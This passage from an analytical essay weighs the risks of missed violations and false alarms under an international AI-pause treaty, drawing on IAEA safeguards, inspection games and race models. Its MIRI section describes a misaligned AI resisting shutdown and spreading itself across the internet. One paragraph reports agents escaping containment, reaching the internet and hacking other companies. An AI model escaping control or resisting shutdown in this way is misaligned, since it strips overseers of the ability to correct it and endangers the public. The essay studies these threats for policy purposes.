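| Detection probability, high level | 90% | 90% |
| Medium level | Not listed | 50% |
| Low level | 20% | 20% |

At the low level, inspectors plan on an 80% chance of missing the diversion. Cost is the likely reason. The 2022 glossary from the IAEA gives a formula for how many items to check:

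items to check = N × (1 − β^(1/D))

N is the number of items, β is the accepted chance of missing the diversion, and D is the smallest number of items a state would have to tamper with to obtain one significant quantity. Suppose there are 100 containers and a state would have to tamper with five. Inspectors have to check 37 containers for a 90% chance of picking at least one of the five, 13 for a 50% chance and 5 for a 20% chance. The formula assumes that inspectors always recognize a container that has been tampered with when they measure it, so the real detection probability can be lower.

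Some plants are too large for any alarm level to work well. Cochran looked at reprocessing plants, which separate plutonium from used fuel. The recorded amount of plutonium typically differs from the amount inspectors measure by 0.5% to 1% of what passes through the plant. A plant that processes 800 tons of fuel a year handles about 8,000 kg of plutonium, so the unexplained difference is 40 to 80 kg, or five to ten significant quantities. Cochran concluded that a state with a large plant could divert one significant quantity in about a month without detection. The 6% error that Dean and Larsen expect in accounts of declared chips would cause a similar problem for an AI agreement.

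An AI agreement couldn't simply copy the IAEA's 1% or 5% false alarm rate, because an IAEA alarm has far milder consequences. The IAEA's 2001 glossary calls an inconsistency in the records a "discrepancy", and inspectors first look for an innocent explanation. A discrepancy of at least one significant quantity becomes a possible "anomaly", which they have to resolve. If the state's explanations are inadequate, the agency can ask for a special inspection. A false alarm at the first stage takes up some staff time. If a country restarted AI development after every such alarm, a 1% rate would be far too high.

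### Waiting for more evidence

After the first suspicious report, a country can wait for more evidence before deciding whether to declare a violation, but waiting leaves it less time to respond.

Suppose a country receives one intelligence report a month. The response window is nine months, as in the earlier example of a 21-month breakout. If its rival is cheating, 60% of reports look suspicious, and if the rival is complying, 20% do. A suspicious report then has a likelihood ratio of 3, and a reassuring one has a ratio of 0.5. Starting from a prior of 5%, three suspicious reports in a row raise the probability of a violation to 59%, and a fourth raises it to 81%.

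The country could act as soon as the probability passes its threshold, or it could wait until the last month of the window and decide then:

| Threshold | When the country decides | Chance of acting in time if the rival cheats | Chance of a false alarm if it complies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 79% | As soon as the probability passes the threshold | 50% | 0.5% |
| 79% | At month nine | 48% | 0.3% |
| 12% | As soon as the probability passes the threshold | 91% | 27% |
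| 12% | At month nine | 73% | 2% |

Waiting makes little difference at the high threshold, because passing it already takes several suspicious reports. At the low threshold, a single suspicious report in the first month is enough to trigger a restart. Waiting until month nine cuts the risk of a false alarm from 27% to 2%, but the country misses more violations. If the two errors are weighted as they are in the 12% threshold, waiting still reduces the expected loss from 0.43 to 0.17. The formula F ÷ (F + M) applies to the last moment when a response would still work. Before then, a country that can still learn more should want to be surer than the formula requires.

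But this assumes the country knows when the window will close. In practice, it doesn't know when the violation began, if there was one. If the rival started six months before the first report, only three months are left, and no run of three reports could raise the country's confidence to the 79% threshold. The country would then need better evidence, a lower threshold or a longer breakout time.

How much a delay matters also depends on how the harm from a violation grows. Rothenstein and Zamir, in *Imperfect Inspection Games Over Time*, assume that the inspector's loss rises steadily from the violation until its detection, so each month of delay adds the same loss. *Timely inspection and deterrence* uses a "critical time" by which inspectors must detect the violation for the agreement to meet its purpose. This is close to the response window, where waiting does no harm until the deadline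 and a finding after it is useless. An AI breakout probably lies between the two, because a rival's secret progress does some harm every month, and the harm could jump once the rival can no longer be stopped.

For checks that continue indefinitely, *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games* (Avenhaus and Okada, 1992) uses average run lengths, the average time before an alarm. A good procedure has a long run length if the party complies and a short one if it cheats. Run lengths suit a permanent agreement better than an alarm rate per check because governments can compare both times directly with the response window.

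### How a violator responds to the threshold

The calculations so far treat p as a fixed number, but a government decides whether to cheat partly by estimating what evidence its rival would act on. Mathematicians study this problem with inspection games, in which an inspector with limited resources checks on a party that might gain by breaking the rules. *Inspection games in arms control* (Avenhaus, Canty and colleagues, 1996) describes the aim as finding an inspection scheme that leads the party to comply, assuming that it would carry out any violation strategically. *Inspection Games over Time* (Avenhaus and Krieger, 2020) contrasts this with quality control, where faults happen at random and nobody tries to hide them.

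A strategic violator will tend to choose the route where inspectors are least likely to catch it. If inspectors catch 95% of violations at declared data centers but only 30% at hidden ones, the relevant detection rate is therefore 30%. Baker and colleagues make the same point about AI verification, but note that the least visible route might be too expensive.

The threshold also affects whether a rival cheats. Suppose Gan's payoffs apply and the alarm catches 57% of violations, with a 1% false-alarm rate. If the monitoring country ignored every alarm, its rival would cheat, because cheating would be worth 3.2 and complying 2.5. Alarms would then be convincing, so the country should stop ignoring them. If the country restarted after every alarm, its rival would comply, because cheating would be worth about 1.9 and complying about 2.5. But every alarm would then be false, so the country should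 stop responding to them.

Neither policy is stable. The two sides are in balance only if the rival cheats about 6% of the time and the country responds to a little over half of its alarms. At 6%, an alarm raises the probability of a violation to 79%, the point at which the country is indifferent between restarting and waiting. If waiting were worth −10 to the country, the rival would cheat only about 0.2% of the time. So p depends partly on the threshold. The surer a country is known to need to be before it acts, the more violations it will face.

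The country can do better by announcing its policy in advance and sticking to it. *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) credits Maschler with introducing this idea, known as inspector leadership. Avenhaus and Okada find that, under reasonable assumptions, a party that knows the inspector's procedure will comply. With Gan's payoffs, a commitment to restart after every alarm deters cheating if the chance of detection is at least:

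(0.7 + 1.5 × false-alarm rate) ÷ 2.2

Without false alarms this is 32%, as in Gan's calculation. With a 27% chance of a false alarm, as in the impatient policy above, it rises to 50%. False alarms weaken deterrence because a party that might be punished even if it complies has less to lose by cheating. If alarms were equally likely whether or not the party had cheated, no alarm rate below 100% would deter it.

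The commitment is hard to keep because, if it deters every violation, the only alarms left are false ones. The government then has to either restart its program in response to an alarm it believes is false, at a cost of 1.5 in Gan's units, or let its rival see that the threat was empty.

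## Why might a missed violation be catastrophic?

The argument that a missed violation would do far more harm than a false alarm has four premises:

1. A covert project can succeed before anyone finds it.
2. Its lead then becomes decisive, or its AI system escapes human control.
3. Nobody can reverse the result.
4. An earlier response would have prevented it.

All four premises have to hold for a missed violation to be catastrophic. A government that thought each one 70% likely, given the ones before it, would put the chance of catastrophe at 24%. At 30% each, the chance would be less than 1%. People who seem to disagree wildly about the danger of missed violations may therefore differ only moderately about each premise.

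### Domination and loss of control

The second premise covers two catastrophes that Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) distinguish in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*: being overtaken by a rival and losing control of AI altogether. (Their third risk is that a race triggers a war.) A violator that comes to dominate wins while everyone else loses, but if people lose control of the AI, the violator loses too.

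A covert project could lose control of the system it builds even if it has no lead over other projects. A country that restarts its own AI development may stop a rival from dominating it, but this does nothing to contain the rival's system, and it adds a second project that could lose control. To address the risk of losing control, the response has to stop the violator's project.

Governments will disagree about the danger of losing control of their AI, and the one that worries about it least is the most likely to cheat on a treaty. It may also take the fewest precautions. Scher and colleagues call the incentive to break their proposed treaty "illusory" because a government that expected to lose control would have no reason to cheat, but that reasoning doesn't apply to a government that expects to keep control.

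*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) points out that the two catastrophes partly exclude each other. A country has to stay in control of its AI to dominate anyone, and very rapid progress makes that harder. This is a good reason to doubt that a violator would end up ruling the world, but other countries would still be in danger if it lost control of its AI.

### Hiding a project for long enough

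Published estimates of breakout time and detection delay differ too much to settle whether a covert project could succeed unseen. But success becomes more plausible over time if research continues. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed to train a model of a given capability falls threefold each year. At that rate, after five years, 10,000 hidden chips could do what would have taken 2.4 million at the start. Progress also comes in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the requirement about sevenfold, equivalent to roughly two years of ordinary progress.

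Counting chips gives no warning of such jumps. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) gives the example of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that surprised senior American officials in January 2025. The episode suggests that a government can watch a rival's chips closely and still misjudge what the rival can do with them, though it isn't evidence about hidden projects, because DeepSeek released the model to the public. OpenAI's *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026) adds that advances made inside a small data center may be essentially impossible to see from outside.

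Scher and colleagues expect a determined intelligence service to notice a project with many researchers and chips. They are less confident that it would notice a few people using ordinary hardware to develop an alternative to current methods.

The history of arms control is less reassuring, because two states hid large weapons programs for about a decade or longer. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then expanded its biological weapons program, partly behind a supposedly civilian organization called Biopreparat. The program eventually employed tens of thousands of people. When anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk in April 1979 and killed at least 66 people, Soviet authorities blamed tainted meat.

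The United States raised its suspicions in 1980, five years after the convention took effect, but outside scientists disagreed for years about the Soviet explanation. In 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of the institutes, defected to Britain and described the program from the inside. President Boris Yeltsin admitted the violation in 1992, so it took 17 years from the convention's start to reach a finding that nobody could seriously dispute. The only people known to have died were Soviet citizens, and the Soviet Union never used the new weapons in a war. The convention had no inspectors, so the case is little evidence of how well inspections work.

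Iraq belonged to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the IAEA regularly checked its declared material at the Tuwaitha research center. After Israel bombed a reactor there in 1981, Iraq secretly began working on uranium enrichment, some of it in other buildings on the same site. The inspectors visited only what Iraq had declared, and the program went undetected for about ten years. They learned its scale in 1991, after Iraq had lost the Gulf War.

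By then Iraq had made no more than a few grams of weapons-grade uranium. But after invading Kuwait in 1990, it had also started a crash program to make one bomb from reactor fuel that the IAEA was monitoring, and the war interrupted this work. The missed violation did little harm to other countries, largely because Iraq started a war before it had a weapon. In 1997 the IAEA approved a stronger model agreement that lets inspectors look for undeclared material.

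Both cases support the premise that a state can hide a big project for years. They are much weaker evidence about what happens next, because neither technology sped up its own development. A stock of anthrax doesn't help scientists invent a better weapon, and the American nuclear deterrent still worked after 17 years of Soviet cheating.

A missed AI violation might have much worse consequences than Soviet and Iraqi cheating did, because AI progress could accelerate. In Gan's model, a leading country working at full speed takes 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. The first half of that distance takes 15 months and the second takes only three. Inspectors who found a project at the halfway mark might think they had caught it in good time, when only three months remained. Gan took the 18 months from a scenario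 and assumed the rate of acceleration, so the model is not a forecast, but the mild consequences of Soviet and Iraqi cheating aren't evidence against it.

### Turning a lead into a decisive advantage

*Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) counts an advantage as decisive only if its holder can keep it indefinitely. The usual argument is that AI able to do most human work would greatly speed up a country's economy and research, and that the resulting economic and technological superiority would then make it militarily superior. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes the further claim that beyond a certain point the leader can permanently maintain or widen its lead.

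Pruet and colleagues give an example of how this could upset the nuclear balance. Nuclear-armed submarines deter an attack because they are hard to find. If AI made research on undersea sensing ten times faster by 2030, the field would make a century's worth of progress by 2040. The United States is planning twelve new Columbia-class submarines. Before the last one entered service, research on finding them would have advanced further than it would have at the earlier pace over the fleet's whole planned life.

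Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that leads will grow large enough. If each generation of AI is only slightly better than the last, no single step is decisive, and the leader may need to be many generations ahead. Rivals can prevent that by stealing or distilling the leader's models, or by sabotaging its data centers. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum report that AI companies are generally thought to be at level two or three on a five-level security scale, where only the top level can stop a well-resourced state that makes theft a priority.

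These points are more persuasive about an open race than about a missed violation. Nobody can plan to steal from a project they don't know about, and countries obeying a pause aren't building the next generation themselves. A hidden lead could therefore last as long as the secret does, but it would probably grow slowly because the project has few chips.

Small leads might also matter more than Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect. Pruet and colleagues describe plans that contain traps, such as a rearrangement of supply lines that looks attractive until many moves later. If one side's AI can plan just far enough ahead to detect the trap and the other side's can't, a modest difference in planning ability gives one side options the other can't counter. It is unclear whether real conflicts often work like this.

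### Overtaking without winning

A violator can overtake a paused leader and still not finish first. Gan's simulation has a follower that starts six months behind and cheats from the first day of a three-year pause, while the leader notices nothing and restarts on schedule. The table adds two entries, the follower's position at month 36 and the date when the leader regains first place, which come from solving Gan's equations:

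| Month | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | The follower starts cheating |
| 12 | The follower overtakes the paused leader |
| 36 | The leader restarts; the follower is about a fifth of the way from the model's first milestone to its last |
| about 38 | The leader moves back in front |
| 39.6 | The leader reaches the last milestone, AI that surpasses human scientists in every field |

Once the follower is ahead, it has nobody to copy, and its own research is only 13% as fast as the leader's at the same capability and date. By the time the leader restarts, the follower has made as much progress in two undisturbed years as the leader would have made in the first ten months of a full-speed program.

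In this example, a violation that nobody ever detects would be decisive only if the follower could use its lead during the roughly 26 months it lasted. The follower might, for instance, use its better AI to damage the leader's data centers or to force a political concession.

The result also depends on the follower being weak. Two equal rivals would start the pause at the same level, and one that secretly ran its entire research program from the first day would reach the last milestone after 18 months, halfway through the pause. But a program of that size would be very hard to hide. A project small enough to escape notice for years would probably be too slow to finish first, unless the rival stole a more advanced model or found a much more efficient method.

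### Nuclear retaliation

Even a country with far better AI would have to worry about nuclear weapons. *Demonstrating Restraint* points out that a decisive advantage requires reducing the expected harm from retaliation to a level the attacker would accept, and that several demanding technical conditions would have to hold at once. Rendall and colleagues cite the political scientist James Fearon, who thinks other states could adopt countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome.

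If 200 warheads survive a first strike and missile defenses have a 99% chance of stopping each one, there is an 87% chance that at least one gets through, assuming the failures are independent. To have a 95% chance of stopping all 200, the defenses would need a 99.97% chance of stopping each one, and nobody could test them under real conditions beforehand.

AI might still help a country overcome nuclear deterrence. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, argue that a state with truly effective missile defense could launch a first strike without fear of retaliation, even if many enemy weapons survived. Better submarine detection would help by letting the strike destroy more warheads, leaving fewer to intercept. A dominant country might not even need to attack. It could use economic pressure or steal secrets, which nuclear weapons deter much less well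 than conquest because a threat to start a nuclear war over something like a trade demand is hard to believe.

Still, anyone who calls a covert lead decisive has to explain what would happen to the other side's nuclear weapons, and a vague appeal to superior intelligence isn't enough. But Rendall and colleagues warn against confident predictions in either direction, comparing people who guess what a superintelligence could do to gorillas pondering how humans might defeat them.

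### How fast capability becomes power

An AI model doesn't give a country much power until it changes what armies, factories and governments do. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan argue in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026) that how fast AI transforms society will depend more on how fast people and organizations change than on progress in capabilities. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research. But they see a growing gap between tasks with checkable answers and open-ended ones, and they report that expert reviewers rejected the research papers written by leading AI agents.

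AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials take years, so patients benefit much later. *AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) claims that the use of AI in safety-critical areas lags decades behind innovation.

Militaries may have the same problem. Pruet and colleagues interviewed senior figures in national security, who often named adoption as the decisive factor. Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the US Navy, told them that AI's effect on the military depends mainly on how well the military absorbs it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that military strength depends on large numbers of weapons such as drones, and that slow progress in robotics may limit how fast anyone can build them.

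Much of this work is also hard to conceal. A violator can train a model in a few hidden buildings, but it can't easily equip an army with new weapons in secret. Other countries would get another, later chance to notice the violation, possibly before the violator's advantage became decisive.

Two things weaken this objection. Kapoor and colleagues are describing society as a whole, where regulators, professions and public opinion slow adoption. A government preparing a secret attack could ignore most of these constraints. Some uses, such as cyberattacks, also need little adoption, because a small specialist unit could carry them out without new factories. So the objection suggests that an overnight conquest is unlikely, but it doesn't rule out a crippling attack by a violator that only needs its lead to last a few months.

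### MIRI's case that any superintelligence is a disaster

MIRI, where Scher and colleagues drafted their treaty, worries less about who builds superintelligence than about whether anyone can control it. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI progress won't stop at the human level, and that a superintelligence is very likely to pursue goals and very likely to pursue the wrong ones. It concludes that if researchers build one with anything like current methods, "the expected outcome is human extinction".

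An AI could end up with the wrong goals because of how developers make it. As Scher and colleagues explain, an automated process produces its behavior by adjusting hundreds of billions of numbers or more, and no one can edit those numbers by hand to give the system a particular goal. Developers also haven't solved easier problems, such as stopping users from tricking a model into breaking its rules. A system with the wrong goals could kill people merely as a side effect of using resources they need to live.

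If this is right, the size of a violator's lead hardly matters, and nuclear retaliation is no defense. Slow adoption gives only partial protection. To act in the physical world, an escaped system would need people and machines, but Rendall and colleagues suggest that it could copy itself across the internet and persuade people to help it.

MIRI's confidence is unusual. In a 2023 survey that Scher and colleagues cite, 38% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, once AI could outperform people at every task. Rendall and colleagues quote another researcher who concludes that it is hard to be extremely confident either way. Scher and colleagues reply that their policy doesn't need certainty, because no government should accept even a 10% chance of extinction.

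That reply is a good reason to have an agreement, but a weaker measure of the harm from one missed violation, since most violations would never get as far as superintelligence. The 10% has to be multiplied by the chance that the covert project succeeds. If that is also 10%, a missed violation adds about one percentage point to the risk of extinction. This is still terrible, but a race started by a false alarm could easily add more.

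Recent incidents lend some support to the claim that developers can lose control. In a retrospective published a year after *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) recount how AI agents broke loose inside OpenAI in May 2026, reached the internet and were hacking other companies by July. OpenAI didn't disclose this until the end of July, and a covert project would have even more reason to keep quiet about an escape. But people regained control of those agents, so the incidents show that containment can fail without showing that the failure would be permanent.

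### Whether anyone could undo it

Countries have overcome a rival's head start before. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949, but it didn't use them to dominate the Soviet Union, which built its own. By that precedent, a violator's advantage would be dangerous for a few years and then fade.

The Soviet Union caught up because the United States didn't stop it from trying, which weakens the precedent. A country with a decisive advantage in AI could shut down its rivals' data centers, and it might feel compelled to, since it would know better than anyone what a second superintelligence could do. It could also use its AI to watch for new attempts. Lasting domination is therefore possible, though it would require a government that stays united, competent and in control of its AI for decades.

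Loss of control is more plausibly irreversible. Rendall and colleagues argue that people could not simply switch the system off, because almost any goal would give it a reason to prevent that. They think people can stop it only before it reaches superintelligence. Extinction would be permanent, but some failures leading up to it would not be.

### MIRI's answer: proof of compliance under threat of force

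MIRI thinks that finding a covert project early would help a great deal, because it expects leaders who believed in the danger to take extreme measures. The MIRI researcher who estimated how many chips would escape monitoring calls this "verification at gunpoint". A government that couldn't prove it had stopped dangerous work should expect others to destroy its means of continuing. Leaders who found the existing inspections unconvincing would spend billions on better ones or insist on more intrusive ones.

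The draft treaty reflects this attitude in its very short deadlines. A country accused of a violation has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself, half the time the Chemical Weapons Convention allows. If the treaty's executive council orders a special inspection, the country has to let inspectors in within 24 hours. The council can then demand more monitoring, require the country to give up chips or call for sanctions.

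As a last resort, the treaty permits "Protective Actions", which include cyberattacks, seizing chips and military strikes on AI hardware. A single member can take them if there is "credible evidence" that someone is building superintelligence or is about to. That member must state publicly what it is targeting and when it will stop. The other members promise not to retaliate against a measured action, and the council reviews whether the action complied with the treaty.

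This approach puts the burden of proof on the suspect, which amounts to a very low decision threshold. It makes sense if a missed violation could kill everyone. But the required proof may not exist, since even a country that shows inspectors every chip it has declared can't easily prove that it has no others.

What MIRI expects depends on governments sharing its view of the danger, and Scher and colleagues concede that in mid-2025 neither the United States nor China was concerned enough to agree to a halt. They expect this to change as leaders learn more. Even then, the country that cheats will probably be one whose leaders remain unconvinced, so the threat has to deter people who think the technology is safe enough to build.

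Force would also have to work against a nuclear power. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war to stop the other from doing something that looks harmless. They add that either might risk war, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis, if it could see that the other's AI was rapidly improving itself. That evidence would be the most likely to persuade a government to use force, but by the time it appeared there might be only months left, and force would have its lowest chance of working.

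The treaty's own rules could cause delay too. The council has to approve each special inspection by consensus, and its first members would be the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of itself. Both would still have their own intelligence services, and a refusal would look suspicious, but it wouldn't prove a violation.

A successful response might only postpone the problem. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that threats against data centers would slow AI progress without stopping it permanently, because research on better algorithms and chips doesn't depend on a few large sites. MIRI's treaty would ban that research as well, but a secret research group is harder to find than a data center. A delay is still worth a lot if people use it to learn how to control advanced AI systems.

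Scher and colleagues acknowledge that leaders might one day have to weigh the risk of a covert project against the risk of abandoning the treaty and building superintelligence themselves. A government that mainly fears domination could see building it first as a way to avoid being dominated, but one that accepts MIRI's argument would expect that to bring about the same disaster sooner.

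## Why might a false accusation be catastrophic?

A false accusation could start the race that the agreement exists to prevent. The accuser restarts its AI development or attacks the data centers it suspects. The accused country, which has complied, responds the same way. Monitoring ends, and both countries build AI as fast as they can, with less safety work than before. If racing is dangerous enough, this could be worse than the violation the accuser feared.

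### From accusation to race

The accused could in theory treat the accusation as an honest mistake and wait for the accuser to notice. But it knows only that it has complied, so either the monitoring went wrong or the accuser wanted an excuse to restart. Suppose it had put the chance that the accuser was looking for an excuse at 5%. A country looking for an excuse would certainly make an accusation, while an honest one would accuse an innocent party only when the monitoring gave a false alarm, say 1% of the time. The probability that the accusation is a pretext is then:

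0.05 ÷ (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.01) = 84%

With a 5% false-alarm rate it would be 51%. As monitoring becomes more accurate and false alarms become rarer, each one therefore looks more like a lie to the country that knows it is innocent.

Even if the accused doesn't suspect its accuser of lying, it has a reason to respond. Political scientists call this a security dilemma. As Gan summarizes Robert Jervis's account, a country's effort to protect its own position can provoke a response that leaves both sides worse off. The dilemma is severe for AI because a program to catch up with an imagined violator looks the same as a program to overtake an honest partner.

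The accuser would be unlikely to let foreign inspectors watch a program it had restarted for its own security, and the accused would be unlikely to admit inspectors from a country that had just attacked it. Each would then have to guess how far the other's program had advanced. Stopping again would also be difficult. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) models firms whose progress creates a shared risk of disaster. When that risk is high compared with profits, each firm would prefer to stop if and only if its rivals do. If the firms can't easily see who has stopped, they enter a war of attrition, each holding out in the hope that the others will quit first. Two governments without inspectors could get stuck in the same way, even if both regretted the race.

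Restarting also takes computing power away from safety research. In Gan's model, a developer at full speed spends half its computing power on making models more capable and 5% on safety. During a pause it can move that half into safety, and its safety knowledge then grows about 2.2 times as fast. A false alarm would reverse this shift just as the danger started to rise.

### What race models say about mistaken beliefs

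The standard model comes from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). Each team has a capability level and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, capability minus safety, builds the first AI. The AI works with a probability equal to the team's safety level, and otherwise there is a disaster for everyone. All teams have the same level of "enmity", which ranges from 0, where they don't care who wins, to 1, where a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

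If everyone knows everyone's capability, the leader chooses:

safety = lead over the nearest rival ÷ enmity (up to a maximum of 1)

At that level, the runner-up gains nothing by cutting its own safety to get ahead. Take a leader with a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 0.5. It chooses a safety level of 0.6, so the risk of disaster is 40%. Now a false report convinces the leader that its lead is only 0.1. If it acts on this belief as it would on a true one, its safety falls to 0.2 and the risk doubles to 80%. If the accusation also raises enmity to 1, the risk is 90%. Nothing about the rival has changed. (Armstrong and colleagues don't model mistakes, so this extends their result.)

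They also compare how much the teams know. With two teams, each equally likely to have any capability between 0 and 1, their formulas give these average risks of disaster:

| What the teams know | Enmity 0.5 | Enmity 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, even about themselves | 0% | 50% |
| Only their own capability | 56% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

More information can make a race more dangerous, because teams that know they are close cut corners to win. But real governments know something about their own programs, so losing inspectors would move them from the bottom row to the middle one. At the lower level of enmity, that raises the risk from 42% to 56%, and if enmity also rises, the risk reaches 67%.

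Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck. Each state's chance of winning depends on its score, *k*, and on how decisive the race is, *m*:

chance that state 1 wins = e^(m × k₁) ÷ (e^(m × k₁) + e^(m × k₂))

With a lead of 0.1, a state wins 52% of the time if *m* is 1, 65% if *m* is 6 and 99% if *m* is 50. More decisive races, those with a higher *m*, are usually more dangerous because a small cut in safety then greatly increases the chance of winning. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' main example, knowing the rival's capability makes the race safer when *m* is below 6 and more dangerous when it is above 6. Nobody knows how decisive an AI race would be. They suggest that states which expect fast, predictable progress probably believe *m* is high, and these states are the most likely to panic over a report of cheating.

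Their best example of a mistaken belief is the "missile gap". In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted of mass-producing long-range missiles, and the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union would have hundreds as early as 1959. The United States quickly built up its own force. When it learned of the mistake in 1961, it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. Correcting the estimate did not stop the buildup, and by 1965 the United States had more than 1,000 missiles.

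South Africa, by contrast, completed its first nuclear weapon in 1979 and had built five more by 1990, but this didn't start an arms race because its rivals didn't know how far it had got. South Africa had not yet joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, so this wasn't a violation, but it shows that a real weapons program that draws no response can do less damage than a mistaken intelligence estimate that one exists.

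In these models, a false report that convinces a state it is hopelessly behind may lead it to give up racing and develop more safely. The worst report is one that makes the rival look close or slightly ahead, as a finding of secret cheating usually would. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that falling behind tends to make development less safe. But all this work assumes that a race is already under way, so it is better evidence about how badly a false alarm could end than about how likely a false alarm is to start a race.

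### Sabotage on suspicion

In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a policy called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). States would deter each other from seeking dominance through AI by threatening to sabotage any project that seemed likely to achieve it, with cyberattacks at first and missiles if necessary. The name echoes mutual assured destruction (MAD), in which a state retaliates after a nuclear attack, but a state following MAIM would act first, based on its judgment of what a rival was doing. If it misjudged the rival, it would attack an innocent project. Because MAIM doesn't require an agreement between states, nobody else would have to accept that judgment before the attack.

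Jason Ross Arnold argued in AI Frontiers that AI progress is too hard to observe for sabotaging rivals' projects to be a safe policy. The United States might see China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that it was racing ahead, when it was preparing a national cloud computing service. American sabotage could then lead to retaliation and escalation. Chips and data centers are poor guides to progress, and the work is spread across many laboratories. States would also have a motive to understate their progress, so their reassurances would be weak evidence. Spying to check on a rival could look like an attempt to steal its technology.

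Arnold warns that fear alone could cause an attack. A government with nothing to hide may still reason that its rival suspects it and will therefore strike, so it had better strike first. The rival can follow the same reasoning. Poor observation then makes both sides more dangerous, even if neither is building anything.

Wildeford argues in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work* that nuclear deterrence has a clear red line, a nuclear attack, but AI development has no single event that everyone would recognize as the moment to respond.

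Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. They expect intelligence agencies to spy on rival projects and prepare to disrupt them whatever anyone proposes. MAIM would bring some order to this through discussions of red lines, measures that let each side verify what the other is doing, and escalating responses that start with mild sabotage. They name one red line, a large fleet of AI systems designing the next generation without people, but add that deterrence can work with vague lines. The United States has never specified exactly which cyberattacks would provoke a nuclear response, yet nobody has taken down its power grid. Most projections give months to years between fully automated research and superintelligence, which they think is enough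 time to act.

If countries are already racing, the danger of conflict exists anyway. Under a working agreement, however, a mistaken attack creates a conflict between countries that had stopped competing. If the suspicion is wrong, mild sabotage does less harm than a missile strike, but it may do little to correct the mistake. Hendrycks and Khoja say that deterrence works even if nobody can tell who carried out the sabotage, but an innocent country hit by an anonymous cyberattack has no accusation to answer and so no way to clear its name.

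They also argue that if a rival protects its data centers against sabotage and ignores demands for transparency and negotiation, this will amply confirm to others that its intentions are hostile. But an innocent country would also protect its data centers after an attack, and might refuse to admit inspectors from the country it blamed, so its reaction to a false accusation would look like proof of guilt.

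### When acting on a true finding makes things worse

Restarting makes sense only if it leaves a country better off than waiting. In Gan's model, a country that has correctly identified a violation gains by restarting when:

(1 − p₂) × value of control regained > extra development cost + (p₂ − p₁) × value of everything else

Here p₂ is the chance of catastrophe if both countries race, and p₁ is the chance if only the violator advances. In Gan's illustrative payoffs, the control regained is worth 2, everything else is worth 1, the extra cost is 0.6 and p₁ is 20%. If p₂ is 40%, the left side is 1.2 and the right side is 0.8, so the country should restart. If p₂ is 80%, the left side falls to 0.4 and the right side rises to 1.2. The two sides are equal when p₂ is about 53%, and above that the country does better not to restart, even if the violation is proven.

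In Gan's version of the AI Futures Project's scenario, where an immediate race carries an 80% risk, this rules out restarting the race until month 6.1. Before then the threat to restart isn't credible, so no amount of monitoring can deter cheating. With the baseline monitoring cost, cooperation holds only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. Lowering the race risk to 28% makes the threat credible from the first day, but the countries then gain so little from cooperating that they would pay for the monitoring only until month 0.1.

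A missed violation is therefore not always the worse error. If restarting would be a mistake even against a guilty rival, then missing the violation doesn't make the decision about restarting any worse, and stronger evidence wouldn't change that decision. So someone who thinks a race would almost certainly kill everyone can't use that belief to argue for restarting on weak evidence. They could still argue for stopping the violator by other means, such as sanctions or sabotage, as long as these didn't start a race.

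The result depends on how bad defeat would be. At an 80% risk, racing is worth −0.2 in Gan's units and waiting is worth 0.6. A government that thought defeat bad enough to value waiting at less than −0.2 would restart.

The harm from a false alarm also changes during a pause. These are the chances of catastrophe in Gan's model if a three-year pause ends early and both countries then race:

| Month when the pause ends | Chance of catastrophe | Added by ending early |
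|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 78 points |
| 12 | 27% | 25 points |
| 24 | 7% | about 4 points |
| 36 | 2.3% | none |

Over the same two years, the time a follower needs to catch up falls from 12 months to under 6. A false alarm therefore does the most harm early in a pause, when there is also the most time to check it, so governments should demand stronger evidence then than later. These figures assume that the danger ends when the first country reaches the most advanced AI. If the other country's program remains dangerous until it finishes too, a two-year pause still leaves a 79% chance of catastrophe, compared with 99% for an immediate race. A false alarm would then do much less harm, because the pause would have achieved less.

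### Four suspicions and what followed

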